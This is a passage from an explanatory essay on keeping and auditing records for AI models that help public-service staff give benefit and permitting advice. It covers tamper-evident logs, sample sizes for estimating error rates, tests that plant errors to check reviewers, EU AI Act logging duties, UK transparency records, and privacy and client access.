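| The draft cites the provision on travel to work | The citation doesn't support the claim |
| The same question got a right answer until the model changed | An upgrade made the tool worse |
| The draft was right, and the officer changed yes to no | The officer introduced the error |
| The draft and the note are both right, but the client remembers different advice | The record can't settle it |

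The investigator can then search the log for every other answer that relied on the 58-cent page. This may do more good than resolving the complaint, because most people who are wrongly told not to claim never find out. If the log links to the case files, the office can phone the people affected.

A client might reasonably wonder whether the agency altered the record before showing it to her. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that a regulator may ask for proof, months later, that nobody modified a log. One way to provide it is to give each entry a short digital fingerprint computed from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to recompute its fingerprint and all the later ones, and an outside body that holds a copy of a recent fingerprint will see that it no longer matches.

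### Checking a random sample

Complaints reveal particular errors but not how common errors are. To estimate the error rate, an auditor has to check a random sample of answers, including those nobody complained about.

Suppose 5% of all answers are wrong. The chance that 59 randomly chosen answers contain no error is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. An auditor who checks 59 answers and finds no error can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. In general, to support a rate below *p* she needs a clean sample of at least

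*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

which gives 299 answers for a rate below 1%. If she finds an error or two, she can still support the same claim, but only with a larger sample.

| Errors found | Answers needed for a rate below 5% | Answers needed for a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

An auditor has to choose the sample size and the number of errors she will tolerate before she starts checking answers. If she keeps adding answers to the sample until the result looks good, she will pass a bad tool too often. The ICO asks organisations to document the sampling method and size, the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance, and to report the results to senior management.

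Many offices would fail the first test. If 10% of answers are wrong, a sample of 59 will contain no errors only about once in 500 attempts. A more typical result might be 12 errors in 200 answers, which is an error rate of 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 10%. That is precise enough to decide whether the tool needs work, but not to show whether its error rate has fallen by a percentage point or two since last year.

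The arithmetic also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If she catches only half, a clean sample of 59 supports only the claim that the error rate is below 10%. She should check the final advice against the rules in force, not just against the stored passage. She also can't see facts that nobody typed in, so for part of the sample someone has to phone the client or read the case file.

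Rare but serious questions need a separate sample. If demands for repayment came up as rarely in an office as they do in the SNAP benchmark, a sample of 59 answers would include only one or two about them. The office could instead sample 59 of the cases in which staff told a client not to claim. Checking 59 cases at 15 minutes each would take about 15 hours, compared with about 75 hours for 299.

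### What acceptance rates can reveal

Logs also make it easy to count how often staff accept a draft unchanged. Suppose a random sample shows that the tool is wrong in 15 of every 100 drafts. An officer who accepts 99 of them must have accepted at least 14 wrong ones, because only 85 were right. But if she accepts 85, the rate is as ambiguous as Caddy's 80%, because it doesn't show whether the drafts she accepted were the correct ones.

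The 99% is grounds for suspicion but not proof, because the 15% is an average and this officer may get easier questions than her colleagues, which the tool nearly always answers correctly. The time she spends on each draft is another clue. A 200-word draft takes about 48 seconds to read at 250 words a minute, so someone who approves it after five seconds has probably not read it, unless she dealt with the same question an hour ago. A screen left open for three minutes doesn't show that she read the draft, since she may have been talking to the client.

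The office learns more from edits if it separates changes of wording from changes to a figure, a condition or the conclusion. An officer who softens the tone of every draft will have a high editing rate but may never have checked a fact. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that agencies track when and how staff step in, partly to find out whether staff use that power unfairly. For example, officers might correct refusals more often for some groups of clients than for others.

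These figures are most useful for deciding where the auditor should sample next. If managers set a target for edits, staff will meet it by making trivial changes.

### Drafts that are wrong on purpose

Nevada could test its referees by planting errors in drafts, and other offices could use the same method to measure how well their staff check drafts. The test can run in a copy of the system, where no draft can reach a client.

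Suppose ten officers each receive 20 drafts, four of which are wrong. Together they stop 28 of the 40 wrong drafts, or 70%, and reject 8 of the 160 sound ones, or 5%. The confidence interval for the 70% is about 55% to 82%, but it should be somewhat wider because each officer's results depend on her own habits. If 10% of the live tool's drafts are wrong, these officers would miss around three wrong drafts in every hundred they review, with a range of two to five.

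Forty wrong drafts, eight for each of the five kinds of failure, are too few to compare the kinds. Even if the officers caught all eight garbled figures, their long-run miss rate for such errors could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence.

The office can make its test errors realistic by taking them from complaints it has already traced. It should count separately any error that staff could not have caught, such as an outdated rate that also appears in their sources. Staff will probably catch fewer errors on a normal day than in a test, because the test keeps them alert.

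### What the AI Act requires

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the supplier's monitoring after sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, this requirement applies to benefit systems from December 2027.

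The article lists minimum fields only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. For a tool that assesses benefit claims, the supplier must decide what to record. A supplier could plausibly satisfy the article with logs that show a drop in performance but don't include the passages used for one client's answer.

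The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Suppliers have the same minimum. Six months would be long enough for the complaint in November, but not for a client who learns of the error after a year. Because SNAP can restore up to 12 months of benefits lost through an agency's error, an American office would do better to keep its records for about 18 months, which leaves time to investigate. The European duty covers only logs under the organisation's control, so an agency whose supplier hosts the tool should secure access to the logs in its contract.

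Many grounded assistants will probably not be subject to these duties. In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the European Commission says the benefits category doesn't cover a tool that uses anonymised data to match people with suitable support services and pre-fill their applications, because the tool isn't meant to evaluate eligibility. A tool that only looks up rules has at least as good a case for being excluded. An agency still has good reason to keep the same records voluntarily.

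### A British record read closely

In the United Kingdom, public bodies instead publish a description of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions with a public effect or deals directly with the public, under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). The government began making the standard mandatory in phases from March 2024, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). It now binds central departments and arm's-length bodies, and OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reports 125 published records.

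A record under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) has a short summary for the public and a longer section on ownership, human review, appeals, data and risks. According to the standard, most teams need three to five hours to write one once they have the information. An investigator can't use the record to reconstruct an answer because it describes the tool, but it should list what logs exist and whom to ask for them.

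The Environment Agency's *Regulatory Guidance Assistant*, published on 3 September 2026, describes a tool that answers questions from officers who handle permits for small sewage discharges by finding and citing the relevant guidance. The pilot is planned for about 150 staff.

The agency stores the officers' questions, the assistant's responses and some metadata. By default it deletes these transcripts after about 30 days, so they would no longer exist if an applicant complained after four months. Administrators can extend or shorten that period, or switch storage off. Appeals go through the normal permitting process, and the agency doesn't explain how an appeal would preserve a transcript or connect it to the permit file.

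Reconstruction would also be difficult in other ways. The software refreshes the guidance at eight every morning, which helps accuracy but means an investigator needs the version from the right day. The agency promises version control for its documents. The model upgrades automatically whenever its provider releases a new stable version, and the agency has not yet set a schedule for maintenance and review. Unless the metadata include the model version, nobody could tell whether an upgrade had caused an error.

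The record also contradicts itself. The agency writes that a permitting officer reviews every output, but its list of risks includes that the tool "does not require reviewer validation for high-impact outputs". Perhaps the agency means that no second person has to confirm what the officer has read, but a second reader would be most useful for high-impact outputs. Similarly, the agency writes that it needs no full data protection impact assessment because the pilot processes no personal data, but then writes that an assessment of officers' queries is pending.

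These are faults in a pilot's paperwork, and outsiders can see them only because the agency published it. Other records give less detail on important points such as accuracy. HM Treasury's *HERMeS* covers a chatbot that searches the Treasury's internal documents. Under model performance, it lists OpenAI's scores on general tests such as mathematics and coding. Those scores don't show how often the chatbot answers Treasury questions correctly.

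### Privacy, surveillance and storage

A record complete enough to trace an error contains sensitive facts, because the question itself includes details such as the client's age, illness and journeys. Even tools said to hold no personal data collect it this way. DSIT's *Ask Ops Chatbot* describes a prototype that answers civil servants' questions about personnel rules. Officials considered a data protection assessment irrelevant because the tool had no personally identifiable information. Yet the tool stores the chat history, and one of their sample questions mentions the asker's seven years' service and six-month career break.

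Keeping records for only a short time protects privacy, and the Environment Agency lists it as a safeguard for that reason. But it deletes the evidence needed to trace an error. An office could keep the full record for 18 months when an answer contributed to advice or a decision, and delete all other searches after 30 days. Staff can also leave names out of their questions, and the office can keep the list that connects reference numbers to clients in a separate, more restricted system.

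Storing the records is cheap because they take up little space. The Environment Agency assumes an upper limit of 94 prompts per user every 30 days for planning, which would be about 14,100 for 150 staff. If each record took up 50 kilobytes, a year's worth for those staff would come to less than 9 gigabytes.

Staff have more to lose, because a log of questions also shows what each officer didn't know. Some of ASHABot's nurses avoided answering because they feared that kind of record. Officers who feel watched may turn to a private chatbot, which leaves the office with no record. The Environment Agency rules out measuring individual officers' performance in its pilot. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, but it doesn't give them a veto.

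Records shouldn't be completely anonymous either. Teams at the Treasury share a login to HERMeS, so the login alone can't show who asked a question. The ICO expects organisations to be able to review decisions again if a reviewer turns out to be unreliable, so they need to know which decisions that reviewer made. A fair compromise would be to publish acceptance rates and test results only for whole teams, and to open an individual's records only after a complaint or when a sample reveals a pattern. Officers should be able to read their own records and add an explanation.

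None of this helps if nobody reads the records. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that the service analysed ATRS records in March 2026 to judge how well they increase public understanding and trust. Someone also needs to read the internal logs, and the simplest way to arrange this is to give a named person a few hours a month to check the sample, and the authority to have a page corrected or the tool switched off.

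### What the client may see

The auditor and any court or ombudsman that takes up a case need access to complete records. The supplier needs the faulty drafts and the source passages they were based on, but rarely the client's details. A client who appeals should get the whole record of her own case early enough to use it, because she may be the only person who can spot a factual error in the question put to the assistant, such as a wrong age.

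Without the draft that became her advice, a client can't tell whether a mistake was in the rule or in the facts. An agency might object that drafts are internal notes, and that officers will hesitate to try out ideas if clients can read them later. That is a fair reason to withhold searches that led nowhere, but a weak one for withholding the draft behind the client's advice.

The person affected by an error also has to know that an assistant was involved. Britain's Home Office gives asylum decision-makers a tool called Asylum Policy Search, which finds and summarises the government's notes on conditions in other countries. The minister told parliament that the tool's design follows the "human in the loop" principle (Norris, *Asylum*, 2026). But according to the Open Rights Group, a campaign group, the Home Office has said that people affected won't be told AI was used in their cases. Alsherif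 and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that the tool writes new text, so it can omit facts that bear on a decision. If a summary left out a paragraph about an applicant's home region, her lawyer could compare the refusal letter with the original note, but would have no reason to ask for the summary.

According to EIN, an information service on immigration law, a legal opinion commissioned by the campaign group concludes that the Home Office's use of such tools may breach duties including procedural fairness. The published accounts of the opinion include no court endorsement of that view.

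Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) goes a little further. Its *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy* requires staff to declare that they used AI if someone asks, for example through a request for the data held on them. But the client still has to suspect something before asking. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want benefit recipients to be able to understand how AI was used in their own case, including the factors and scores behind a result. For a document-grounded assistant, the equivalent would be the question staff asked and the passages the assistant used to answer it.

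An agency could include a sentence in its decision letters stating that an assistant helped and giving the record's reference number. Advice at a counter often comes without a letter, so the caseworker could hand the client a slip with the date, the reference number and a one-line summary of the advice, which the client could quote if she comes back later.
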